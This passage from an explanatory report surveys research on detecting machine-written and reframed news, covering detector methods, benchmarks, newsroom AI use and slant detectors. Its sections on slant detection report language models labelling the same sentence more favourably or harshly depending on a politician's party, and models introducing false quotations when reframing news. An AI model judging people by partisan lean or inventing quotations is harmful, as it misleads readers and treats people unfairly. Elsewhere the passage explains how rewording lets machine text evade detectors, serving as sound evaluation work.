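One can be more precise by asking separately who supplied the content and who supplied the wording. *D2C-Routing* (2026) does this with four labels, one for each combination of human and machine. A model's plain paraphrase of a reporter's sentence would have human content and machine wording. The fare sentence is harder to label because the model contributed both a fact (the date of the elections) and the wording, and reframing usually involves both.

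Geng and Poibeau also object, more basically, that a detector must infer how a text was produced from the finished text alone, even though human and machine text overlap. A reporter could easily have written the political version, word for word, without help. Developers also tend to train detectors on responses to simple, direct requests, which are only part of what models can write. Geng and Poibeau conclude that a detector's result is a useful reference under specific conditions but should not be treated as decisive.

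### What human readers can tell

Readers are not a reliable safeguard either. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people. Participants rated each fragment on two sliders, one for whether a machine or a human had written it and one for whether it was fake or legitimate. Separating the questions makes sense because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not fake news. The machine-written fragments came from six older models, including GPT-4o and some small open-weight ones.

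People gave machine and human text almost the same average rating, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The average ratings for all six models were between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human), so people were no better at recognising text from the small models than from the large ones.

The study is weaker than its size suggests, because about 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 were of human text, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way. That would rule out that readers can easily tell the two apart, but not that they have a modest ability to do so. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports that everyone rated at least five fragments, with a median of 12, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people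 average 2.2 each. The finer results, such as a decline in accuracy after about 30 fragments, therefore deserve little weight.

People who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. This fits research cited by Geng and Poibeau, which found that people can learn to recognise machine-written text, some of them very well. An experienced editor may therefore do much better than the average reader. But Loth and colleagues tested fragments written entirely by a model, whereas in the fare sentence even an expert would have only six ordinary words to judge from.

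### How detectors work

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a neural network classifier on texts by people and texts by language models. The network can pick up on any regular difference between them, including ones that nobody thought to look for. For example, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as common in text that models had edited as in human writing, and "consequently" was about 21 times as common. These cues help in a long document, but most single sentences contain none of them, and people use these words too.

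Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* that detectors are often less accurate on text unlike their training examples, and that they may wrongly flag people who write in English as a second language. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which a detector flagged up to 8 percent of genuine scientific abstracts.

Other detectors need no labelled examples and instead measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. The detector then averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

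average log-probability = (1/N) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and wₜ is the token at position t. A high average means that the text is predictable, which suggests that a model wrote it. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, explain why this works. Models mostly choose tokens that are likely in context, while people more often choose an unlikely one, perhaps to be specific or for style. When Luo, Meng and colleagues compared human passages with machine continuations of the same openings, the human passages generally contained more unlikely tokens. The gap was smaller for BBC news than for short stories or Reddit answers. News writing follows strong conventions, which probably makes reporters more predictable than other writers.

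Predictability also depends on the subject. *DACTYL* (2025) recounts an example in which GPT-4 wrote a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Two existing detectors failed to flag the result, because such an odd subject makes even a model's text look surprising. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for this by using two language models:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ cross-perplexity.

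Log-perplexity is the average log-probability with its sign reversed, so it measures how surprising the text is to one model. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to another model. An unusual subject raises both numbers. Suppose the machine-written capybara text has a log-perplexity of 4.0 and a cross-perplexity of 5.0, while a weather report written by a person scores 3.0 on both. Log-perplexity alone would make the capybara text look more human. Dividing log-perplexity by cross-perplexity gives 0.8 for the capybara text and 1.0 for the weather report, which ranks them correctly because a lower score indicates a machine.

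A third kind of detector compares the text with altered versions of itself. *DetectGPT* (2023) introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Make a number of slightly altered copies of the passage.
2. Use a language model to compute the log-probability of the original and of each copy.
3. Subtract the copies' average log-probability from the original's.

A model's text tends to be near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Small changes lower the probability of human text less consistently, because people often choose words that are not the most probable. If a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −50 and its altered copies average −58, the difference is 8. For a human passage, the figures might be −70 and −71, a difference of 1.

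The DetectGPT paper measured the method's performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On machine-written news articles, DetectGPT raised the AUC by more than 0.1 over the best earlier method of its kind for several models. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reduced the computation needed by comparing each token with the alternatives a model might have generated at that point, so it doesn't need altered copies of the whole passage. Some later methods instead have a model rewrite the passage and measure how much it changes.

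These methods can all work very well on suitable text. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, found that Binoculars had an almost perfect AUC on machine-written essays, but only 0.78 on Yelp reviews. However, the methods assume that one author, human or machine, composed the text. The reporter chose most of the tokens in the edited fare sentence, and their predictability reflects those choices, so there is little reason to expect the whole sentence to be at a peak of any model's probability.

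### Why length matters

A single token provides very little evidence of who wrote it, so a detector has to combine evidence from many. As an invented example, suppose that each token's score is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher in machine text than in human text, and that tokens are independent. Averaging n tokens reduces the random variation by a factor of √n, so the separation between machine and human text is 0.2 × √n standard deviations. This is 1.0 for 25 tokens, about the length of the fare sentence, and 4.0 for 400 tokens, the length of a short news article.

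A false positive rate of 1 percent requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. The table shows how many machine texts would score above it. The last column assumes a batch of 10,000 texts of the same length, of which 100 are targets and 9,900 are entirely human.

| Text (illustration) | Separation | Detection rate | Correct and wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, all from a model | 1.0 | 9% | 9 and 99 |
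| 100 tokens, all from a model | 2.0 | 37% | 37 and 99 |
| 400 tokens, all from a model | 4.0 | 95% | 95 and 99 |
| 25 tokens, 30% from a model | 0.3 | 2% | 2 and 99 |
| 400 tokens, 30% from a model | 1.2 | 13% | 13 and 99 |

With single sentences, the detector finds about 9 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 99 others, so only one flag in twelve is correct. With full articles, it finds 95, but about half of its flags are still wrong because the targets are so rare.

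The last two rows describe mixed text, in which a model supplied 30 percent of the tokens, as in the fare sentence. The human tokens dilute the average, so the detection rate for a sentence falls to 2 percent, barely above the false positive rate. Even if we knew exactly which words the model had changed, testing only those words, about eight tokens, would give a detection rate of only about 4 percent.

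Real tokens depend on the ones before them, so a long text usually contains less evidence than this calculation suggests. A good detector, though, may get more than 0.2 standard deviations from each token. In real tests, detection does generally improve with length. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, show that the AUC of four detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, generally rose as texts got longer. Luo, Meng and colleagues cut their test passages to between 30 and 150 words. A detector based on how much predictability fluctuates from token to token was weak at 30 words and improved with longer passages.

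Wu, Cheung and colleagues give a mathematical version of the problem with mixed text. They consider the best possible detector and ask how many sentences it needs to reach a given AUC. When sentences are independent, the number grows at least in proportion to

1 / ((1 − α)² δ²) × ln(1 / (1 − ε)),

where α is the share of the text that resembles human writing, δ measures how different human and machine sentences are on the whole, and ε is the target AUC. If α is 0.7, then 1/(1 − α)² is about 11, so the detector needs roughly 11 times as much text as it would if α were 0. The bus fare illustration gives the same factor, since a text with 30 percent machine tokens needs about 4,400 of them to reach the separation that 400 purely machine tokens provide.

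The theorem is about text that a model wrote in full, in which some passages are so ordinary that anyone could have written them. "Thank you for your letter" is one of the paper's examples. Plain news sentences are often just as ordinary, so even a sentence that comes entirely from a model may contain little evidence that a model wrote it.

### Finding machine-written sentences in a human article

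Researchers have responded by using the surrounding text as extra evidence. In *SenFlow*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test set called MOSAIC from 16,000 documents, half BBC news and half biomedical papers. They hid about 30 percent of the sentences in each document and had one of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2, fill the gaps. Chen and colleagues' early reframing system filled gaps in much the same way, but also aimed for a particular frame.

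The SenFlow detector labels all the sentences in a document together. It starts with evidence about each sentence, such as how predictable its tokens are, then shares information between neighbouring sentences and between similar ones. Finally, it picks the most plausible sequence of labels, favouring runs of the same label because machine-written sentences tend to come in blocks.

Luo, Sun and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages a detector's scores on human and machine sentences and counts both missed sentences and false flags. Random guessing in the right proportions would score about 0.5. SenFlow scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for Binoculars and 0.58 for Fast-DetectGPT, neither of which was designed for single sentences. SenFlow's average fell to 0.87 when the gaps were filled by a model it had not trained on, and to 0.81 when it was trained on news and tested on biomedical text,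 or the reverse. After training only on biomedical text, it scored 0.81 on news sentences from DeepSeek and 0.76 on those from Kimi. These lower figures are a better guide to how it would perform against a propaganda campaign, whose model and subject may both be unfamiliar to it.

These results may be too optimistic for reframed news. The sentences that DeepSeek inserted were about half as long as the human ones around them, and Kimi's were about a third shorter. Detectors could use this difference, which would probably be smaller if a model had to keep a reporter's facts. Luo, Sun and colleagues did not test documents with only 5 or 10 percent machine sentences, or sentences that a model had edited rather than written.

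Li, Zhu and colleagues look for the places where authorship changes. They score every sentence with an existing detector and search for a point where the average score before it differs sharply from the average after it. For a split that leaves a sentences on one side and b on the other, the basic version of their test computes

C = √(ab / (a + b)) × |average before − average after|.

Suppose a ten-sentence article has six human sentences with an average score of 0.2, followed by four machine sentences with an average of 0.8. Then C = √(24/10) × 0.6, or about 0.93. If only the last sentence came from a model, C would be √(9/10) × 0.6, or about 0.57. A single machine sentence is therefore harder to distinguish from chance variation than a block of them. A refined version gives more weight to sentences with more reliable scores, which are usually the longer ones.

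Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how often different methods misplaced the boundaries between authors in 100 news articles, each with one change of author. Their method had an error of 0.10, where 0 is perfect. Labelling each sentence separately had an error of 0.70 and found almost seven boundaries too many in an average article. But a simple majority vote among neighbouring sentences also scored 0.10, so for news the benefit seems to come from pooling neighbouring sentences, and the more sophisticated method added little. Pooling helps least when a model has changed scattered single sentences, which is a likely pattern when an editor reframes a finished report.

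### When the model edits a person's sentence

Luo, Meng and colleagues found it harder to detect a language model's editing than sentences the model wrote alone. They used CoAuthor, a collection of texts that people wrote with suggestions from a language model. Average log-probability separated human sentences from the model's with an AUC of 0.80, but separated human sentences from jointly written ones with an AUC of only 0.65. The best measure they tried reached 0.70 on the second comparison.

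They also tested whether their measures scored a model's revision of a text as more machine-like than the human original. Average log-probability identified the revision 95 percent of the time when Llama 2 had written it. With GPT-4's revisions, all seven measures were right only 41 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Both models are old, but the contrast shows that a measure that works on one model's text may fail on another's. The test was also easier than real detection, because investigators seldom have the original for comparison.

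*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test called OpAI-Bench. It starts with 15,722 human-written documents, including almost 4,000 news articles. Models edited each document in eight rounds, until they had changed every sentence. The edits included polishing, paraphrasing, changing the style, shortening and expanding. The models had instructions to preserve names, numbers and other facts.

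The originals contain no machine editing and every sentence in the final versions is edited, so the published accuracies give a false positive rate for the originals and a detection rate for the final versions. The table shows both rates for news, using detectors not trained on this benchmark.

| Detector | What it labels | Flagged in human originals | Flagged after full editing |
|---|---|---|---|
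| Claude Haiku 4.5, asked directly | Sentences | 8.1% | 27.3% |
| AdaLoc | Sentences | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| DAMASHA | Words | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| GigaCheck | Passages | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| RADAR | Whole articles | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Whole articles | 47.7% | 23.9% |

AdaLoc flagged edited sentences hardly more often than human-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged human-written articles twice as often as fully edited ones, so it did worse than chance here. Bsharat and colleagues report that it detected light edits to news with an F1 of 65 out of 100. That score is misleading because the detector flagged about half of all news articles, whether or not a model had edited them.

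Detectors did better after training on the benchmark, but their results still varied with the subject and the model. How easy an edit was to detect depended on its type as well as the amount of editing. Bsharat and colleagues found that methods for locating the exact machine-written words or passages consistently did worse on news than on essays or scientific abstracts.

OpAI-Bench counts every word of an edited sentence as the machine's, so some of the misses in the table may be words the reporter wrote. It would count all 20 words of the fare sentence. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *MIXDETECT* by labelling only the words that changed. To train their detector, they line up each edited text with its original. Unchanged words score 0, added words score 1, and replacements score between 0 and 1, depending on how far their meaning is from the original word's. Once trained, the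 detector estimates these scores from the edited text alone.

The scores also show how widely and how heavily a model edited a text:

S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words that changed, M is how large the changes were on average, and S is the overall amount of editing. In the fare sentence, 6 of the 20 words are new, so Q is 0.30. If four of them count as additions, with a score of 1 each, and the two that replace "on Tuesday" score 0.6 each, then M is 5.2/6, or about 0.87, and S is 0.26. A text that a model had polished lightly from start to finish could have the same S, with a higher Q and a lower M.

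MixDetect separated changed from unchanged words with an AUC of 0.885. That figure pools words from all the texts, so part of it may come from distinguishing heavily edited texts from lightly edited ones. Within a single text, its average precision was 0.68, so its ranking of the most suspicious words would include a fair number that the person wrote. The ranking could help an editor decide which passages to check, but it falls far short of proving that a machine wrote any particular phrase.

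It does better at judging whole texts. In distinguishing purely human text from text that a model had edited or written, it achieved a macro-F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.57 for Binoculars and 0.56 for Fast-DetectGPT. It also seems to distinguish a model's edits from a person's. Across 86 essays, the average S was about 0.01 for both the first draft and the author's own revision, but 0.59 for a version that a model had edited. Bao and colleagues warn, however, that the scores do not establish authorship with certainty and should not be the only basis for serious decisions.

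A detector of this kind can score only the words that remain. If a model reframes the fare story by deleting the sentence about the frozen weekly pass, the reporter wrote every remaining word, so the correct score for each is 0. Any other authorship detector would also have no machine-written text to find, even though the deletion may mislead readers more than the six added words about the elections.

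None of these tests deliberately uses news that a model has rewritten to favour one side. MOSAIC uses new sentences that fit their surroundings, Li, Zhu and colleagues had models regenerate whole stretches of text, and the editing tests mostly involve polishing, paraphrasing or changes of length. The closest match is probably OpAI-Bench's style edit, which changes the tone of real news sentences while keeping their facts. Liu's 540 reframed articles, which come with lists of recorded edits, would make a better test set. The detection rate for reframed news is therefore unknown, and the results for ordinary editing give little reason to expect a high one.

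Rewording machine-written text also generally makes it harder to detect. The six existing detectors that Hao and colleagues tested on revised machine text had average AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.70, though the team's new method reached 0.96.

### Honest newsrooms use models too

Even a perfect authorship detector would not identify propaganda, because many honest publishers also use language models. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A commercial detector, Pangram, classified about 9 percent of them as partly or fully machine-written. The share was higher in small local papers and on subjects such as the weather and technology. Pangram's errors affect this figure, but it suggests machine-written text was already an ordinary part of the news.

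Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles come from a covert campaign that always uses a model, and that honest publishers use one for 9 percent of the rest. A perfect detector would flag all 100 campaign articles and 891 honest ones. Only about one in ten flagged articles would come from the campaign, and better detection of machine authorship could not improve that ratio.

Failure to disclose AI use doesn't distinguish propagandists from other writers either. In the same audit, a manual check of 200 flagged articles found that 96.5 percent of the authors and 94 percent of the publishers had not disclosed AI use. Opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely as the same papers' news articles to contain machine-written text, and prominent public figures had written many of the flagged ones. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed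 in 2026 also placed mainly opinion columns, so an editor might have got the same detector result for a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" as for one by a well-known politician.

A flag can still give an editor good reason to check an article's facts, since the audit found that flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. But invented claims are evidence of carelessness more than of slant. A local reporter may use a model to tidy the grammar of a fair account. Even an accurate detector would also not flag propaganda written by a person, including any such articles that DC Weekly copied from RT before it began using a model.

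## Detecting the slant itself

A slant detector examines how a text presents its subject, regardless of who wrote it, so it can flag propaganda written by a person and leave alone a fair report that a model has tidied up. But slant is harder to define than authorship. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is slanted even when they know who wrote it and how.

### Frames, wording and techniques

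Researchers have built slant detectors for three tasks. Some detectors name the frame, usually by choosing one from a fixed list such as the Policy Frames Codebook. Others mark biased wording, which means judgemental words used where a neutral word would do. A third group marks persuasion techniques such as name-calling, appeals to fear or a false choice between two options. The table shows what a good detector for each task might find in four sentences about the bus fare.

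| Sentence | Frame | Biased wording | Persuasion technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city council voted on Tuesday to raise the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20. | Policy | None | None |
| Four months before local elections, a city council split 6 to 5 raised the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20. | Political | None | None |
| The council squeezed another 20 cents out of riders. | Economic | "squeezed" | Loaded language |
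| If this fare rise stands, working families will soon be stranded at home. | Economic | "stranded" | Appeal to fear |

The last two sentences are easy to catch. A careful propagandist would prefer the kind of reframing in the second sentence, and only the frame detector distinguishes that sentence from the first. But the label "political" isn't evidence of slant until someone compares it with other versions of the story or with the outlet's usual coverage.

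### How people label slant

Detectors learn from examples that people have labelled, so their quality depends on how much those people agree. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most widely used collection of sentences labelled for biased wording. BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts) contains 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from 14 US news platforms. Annotators marked the words that created the bias, then labelled the whole sentence as biased or not, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

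The experts were master's students with at least six months' experience in the subject. They discussed their decisions with the team every week for the first three weeks, and the team kept a label only if the annotator could justify it. Their agreement was still only 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. Untrained crowd workers reached 0.21 on 1,700 of the same sentences. The crowd workers called 60 percent of those sentences biased, while the experts called 44 percent biased, so training made people more cautious and more consistent.

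The main collections for persuasion techniques come from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test programs on the same language task. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) had six professional annotators mark 536 news articles using a list of 18 persuasion techniques, which the organisers later cut to 14 by merging or dropping rare ones. Two annotators read each article separately, then settled their differences with a third person. Each annotator's agreement with the final labels averaged 0.6, measured on a different scale from BABE's. This figure is somewhat inflated because the annotators had helped decide the final labels.

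The competition had two parts. In the first, programs had to find the passages that used any technique, and the best F1 score was about 52 out of 100. F1 is high only if both the detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct) are high. In the second part, programs received the passages and had to name the technique, and the winner was right 62 percent of the time. It scored 77 on loaded language, the most common technique, but only 8 on a rare category that combined "everyone is doing it" appeals with comparisons to hated groups. The organisers later found a bug in their scoring software, but correcting it hardly changed the ranking.

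SemEval-2023 Task 3 extended the work to 23 techniques in nine languages and added labels for framing (Fettach and De Bie, *BAIT*, 2026). Its articles cover subjects that also feature in real propaganda, such as migration, climate change and the war in Ukraine.

### The best recent scores

Detectors of biased wording have improved slowly. The first one trained on BABE had a macro-F1 of 0.804. *HierBias* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.853 for a detector that also uses the surrounding text, compared with 0.831 for an earlier detector by Ghosh and colleagues. But *LLM BiasScope* (2026) reports 0.858 for the Ghosh detector on BABE. The two papers may have used different test sentences or calculated F1 differently. The difference between their scores for the Ghosh detector (0.027) is larger than the new detector's reported gain over it (0.022).

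A detector may no longer need labelled training examples. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) had three language model agents examine a text from different perspectives and debate their disagreements. The system's macro-F1 on BABE was 83.4 percent, less than a point below the best trained system they cite, and it fell by up to 10.6 points without the debate. However, BABE has been public for years, and Kunjar and colleagues warn that language models may have been trained on such benchmarks, in which case a good score partly reflects memorisation.

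All of these scores also come from sentences that Spinde and colleagues selected by hand, about half of which are biased, an unusually high share. *HierBias* reports a precision of 0.826 and a detection rate of 0.837 for the earlier detector, which implies a false positive rate of about 17 percent in a half-biased set. If only 1,000 of 10,000 sentences in ordinary news were biased, the detector would correctly flag 837 of them and wrongly flag about 1,500 unbiased sentences, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

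Persuasion techniques remain much harder to detect. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), language models given no examples had F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.40 on six broad groups of techniques. The classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) had an F1 of 0.418 across 23 techniques when every instance counted equally, but 0.237 when every technique did, so it evidently detects common techniques better than rare ones. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) argues that picking one technique in a single step is hard for a model, and has the model choose among seven broad categories first.

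People are still better than language models at naming frames. Kunjar and colleagues developed a list of frames for 3,314 articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. Trained coders consistently outperformed generative language models, and smaller, older models sometimes did too. Models are no better at judging an article's overall lean. The best one in Kennedy and colleagues' *Left, Right, or Center?* matched the outlet's label less than half the time.

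### What BAIT asks models to find

BAIT tests whether models can find the passages in a news article that are likely to bias a reader and distinguish them from ordinary reporting. Fettach and De Bie define nine "triggers", each tied to a known error of human judgement. Illusory truth comes from repeating a claim until it feels true, and authority bias from citing credentials in place of evidence. Negativity bias gives bad facts disproportionate weight, and declinism idealises the past by leaving out its problems. The identifiable victim effect comes from telling one person's story, such as opening a report on bus fares with a cleaner who takes six buses a day. The other four are bandwagon appeals, stereotyping, illusory correlation and hindsight bias.

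A detector has to interpret the whole article, not just a passage's wording, to tell whether the passage is a trigger. For example, quoting an expert is normal journalism, and becomes authority bias only if the article never supplies the evidence behind the expert's claim.

Two annotators, one trained in psychology and the other in linguistics, marked triggers in 50 English articles from the SemEval-2023 collection. Fettach then reviewed their labels and produced a final set of 398 triggers. Agreement on whether an article contained a given trigger was measured by Cohen's kappa,

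κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of articles on which the annotators agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For bandwagon appeals they agreed on 45 of the 50 articles. But both marked this trigger so rarely that chance alone would produce agreement of 0.87, so κ was only (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. The average over all nine triggers was 0.53, which is moderate.

Six models then had to name the triggers in each article and copy out the passages responsible for them. The table shows their results after they had seen ten annotated examples. The last row shows one annotator's score measured against the other's annotations.

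| | Naming triggers (F1) | Articles with every trigger right | Locating triggers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.69 | 13% | 0.21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.68 | 8% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.65 | 5% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 9% | 0.22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.17 |
| Two annotators | 0.75 | 36% | 0.50 |

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models approach human agreement on which triggers an article contains, but their own counts make this less impressive. Illusory truth occurs in 45 of the 50 articles, so a program that always named it would have an F1 of 0.95 for that trigger, whereas the models averaged 0.89. A program that named the four most common triggers for every article would score about 0.59 overall, while the models scored between 0.45 and 0.62 when given no examples.

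The best model scored less than half as high as humans at locating the passages, which is the more revealing task. On average, the models found negativity bias in 39 articles and authority bias in 30, compared with 23 and 19 in the final labels. For these two triggers and declinism, only 9 percent of the passages the models marked matched a labelled passage, and 61 percent were in text that the annotators had not marked for any trigger.

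The wrongly marked passages usually contained an obvious cue. Of the unlabelled passages that models marked as negativity bias, 59 percent included a negative word, compared with 20 percent of random passages of the same length. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias and a fact attributed to a public health agency as authority bias. A newsroom that relied on such a tool would get warnings about grim news and properly sourced claims.

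The models had only a one-line definition of each trigger, while the annotators had the full codebook. Training on labelled passages might improve the models. The sample of 50 articles is also too small to compare them on the rarer triggers. But their reliance on obvious cues is a particular weakness in detecting reframed news, which can be calm, well sourced and free of loaded words.

### When the politician's name changes the verdict

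A detector should judge the same words in the same way whoever they describe. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) tested this in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports. They chose only sentences that still made sense with a different name, such as one saying that a person had limited means but had helped to solve a conflict. Seven models classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral towards the politician, in six languages.

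They measured inconsistency with entropy, as Wack and colleagues did for the mix of topics on DC Weekly, so a model that gave a sentence the same label for all 1,319 names would score 0. Every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family.

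These models date from 2024 or earlier, and sentiment differs from slant. But a slant detector often has to judge whether a sentence is hostile to somebody, and a bias in that judgement would make the detector more likely to flag criticism of one party than of another. Replacing real names with plausible fictional ones reduced the inconsistency and usually made the labels slightly more accurate, but did not remove the bias. Investigators could have a model label the text with fictional names, then restore the real ones to see whom the outlet treated well or badly. This would suit an investigation of a campaign like CopyCop, whose leaked instructions listed politicians to favour.

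### True claims and missing facts

Fact-checking will not catch a sentence whose only fault is its emphasis, because it checks each claim separately against evidence. The political version of the fare story makes correct claims about the date of the elections, the vote and the two prices. A reader may infer that the councillors were playing politics, but that claim is not in the sentence, so a fact-checker has nothing to refute. Fact-checking is still worthwhile because models often introduce false quotations when they reframe news.

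An omission is harder still to detect, because the text contains no trace of it. Card stacking, for example, means presenting only the facts that favour one side. Da San Martino and colleagues left it off their list of techniques because an annotator would have had to compare several sources to recognise it.

Comparing reports of the same event can reveal what one of them omits. Suppose five outlets report the council's vote, and an investigator lists the facts in each report. If four mention that the council froze the price of a weekly pass and the fifth does not, the investigator can see the omission but must still judge whether it matters. If all five reports drew on one press release that left out the freeze, the comparison would not reveal the omission.

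In *NewsLens*, Bose (2026) tries to identify omissions automatically. Five agents, all running on a small language model, check an article's facts, criticise it from progressive and conservative viewpoints, look for propaganda techniques, and list what each side has left out. Bose tested the system on 15 articles about four news events. Several outlets covered each event, but the system reads each article in isolation. Its list of omissions is therefore based on what the model predicts such a report would contain, not on what other reporters found.

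The results give little reason to trust that list. The system used only the first 1,500 characters of each article, so something it listed as missing could have appeared further down. In Bose's main example, a report on Kashmir by the Indian outlet Republic World, the system listed independent verification of casualties and the prospects for a diplomatic settlement as missing from both viewpoints. Nearly the same two items appear in the sample answer in Bose's instructions to the model, so it may have copied them. On the war in Ukraine, the system gave an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT a manipulation score of 0.2 out of 1 and one from *The Guardian* 0.6. Differences between left, centre and right-leaning outlets were not statistically significant.

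Hoxha and Qirici compare how outlets cover the same events. Their program grouped 8,358 Albanian articles from 124 sources into events, using shared vocabulary and publication times. A language model then recorded each article's tone and the people it mentioned. The output shows which outlets covered an event, which ignored it, and how differently they treated the same public figure.

This can reveal that an outlet never ran a story, but not that a story it ran left out a fact. A program that tracks names and tone would miss the frozen bus pass. Of the 3,551 events, 2,211 appeared in only one source, so there was nothing to compare. Comparison is probably most often impossible for local stories, where a campaign might also face the least competition. The model's tone labels matched those of GDELT, a large automated news database, only 59 percent of the time, and there were no human labels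 to show which was right. Neither Bose nor Hoxha and Qirici measured how often their systems find a fact that an article has left out.

### The missing neutral baseline

Calling a sentence slanted implies a neutral baseline, but no text is free of framing. Critics can reasonably object that a slant detector treats its makers' own views as neutral, and the data sets give this objection some support. Spinde and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee their experts' neutrality, and they assume that experts can largely set their politics aside. Kunjar and colleagues describe a related risk that researchers will find "coder frames", which reflect their own first impressions, instead of the frames in the news.

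Sometimes the choice of sources builds in a political judgement. For *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) collected articles from sites identified as propaganda by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and Viginum, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference. These organisations may well be right about the sites, which published pro-Russian material on the war in Ukraine. But a detector trained on their choices would be unreliable for judging whether the French government's own messages were propaganda.

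One reply is to measure change instead of bias. Investigators can compare a campaign's rewrite with the original article to see what was added, removed or moved, without deciding whether the original was neutral. Trhlik and Stenetorp's method measures change by subtracting the human article's score from the model's. Measuring change is the most convincing reply for reframed news because there is always an original, though investigators may not be able to find it.

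Hoxha and Qirici instead compare each outlet with the average of all the outlets they collected. For each topic, they subtract the share of negative articles from the share of positive ones. The average result was −0.192, so an outlet at −0.10 counts as more favourable than usual, even though it publishes more negative articles than positive ones. This avoids having to define a neutral tone, but if most outlets leaned the same way, a fair one would appear biased.

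They also argue against reducing bias to a single score, and report tone, treatment of individuals and choice of events separately. Separate labels let a reader object to one judgement and accept another, but each judgement can still be wrong, and different schemes can label the same text differently. Of 12 articles that Fettach and De Bie labelled with authority bias, only 3 had the SemEval label "appeal to authority", because BAIT counts an appeal only when it replaces evidence.

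Another option is to show readers the evidence. *AutoJourn* (2026) highlights suspect passages and gives the type of bias and the detector's confidence in each. The browser assistant names the techniques it finds in each sentence and has a slider for hiding the less certain ones. A reader can then look at the word "squeezed" and decide whether it was fairly flagged. This lets readers challenge the detector's political slant, but it depends on highlighting the right passages, the task models did worst on in BAIT. Highlighting may also make the detector's judgment look more authoritative than it should.

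### New outlets, new topics and rewritten text

Like authorship detectors, slant detectors often do worse on unfamiliar text. According to *HierBias*, the F1 of Ghosh and colleagues' detector fell from 0.831 on BABE to 0.738 on BASIL, a collection of 300 other news articles. *HierBias* scored about 3 percent higher on BASIL, which would be roughly 0.76. Part of the drop may come from a difference in how the datasets define bias. BABE covers only word choice, while BASIL also counts "informational bias", in which a writer sways readers with tangential or speculative facts. Informational bias is more relevant to reframed news.

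A detector with a near-perfect score may have learned habits of wording rather than anything about propaganda. Faye and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the pro-Russian articles from ordinary English news about the war, and it was right 99.7 percent of the time. A much simpler program that only weighed how often words appeared was right 98.5 percent of the time. In the French articles, the two groups differed in details such as whether they wrote "Kiev" or "Kyiv" and how often they named a day of the week. The test articles also came from the same sites as the training articles. Faye and colleagues see no guarantee that the classifiers would work on another topic.

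A campaign that rewrites mainstream reports would remove many such clues, since its articles would keep the vocabulary and structure of the outlets it copied. Rewriting can also reverse the output of a credibility classifier, a program that estimates how trustworthy a text is. Researchers have studied this by using a language model to change the sentiment of news articles while keeping their facts. A classifier that has learned to associate angry language with unreliable news may accept a false story if it is written calmly, or reject an emotional one that is true.

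## Tracing a campaign across many articles

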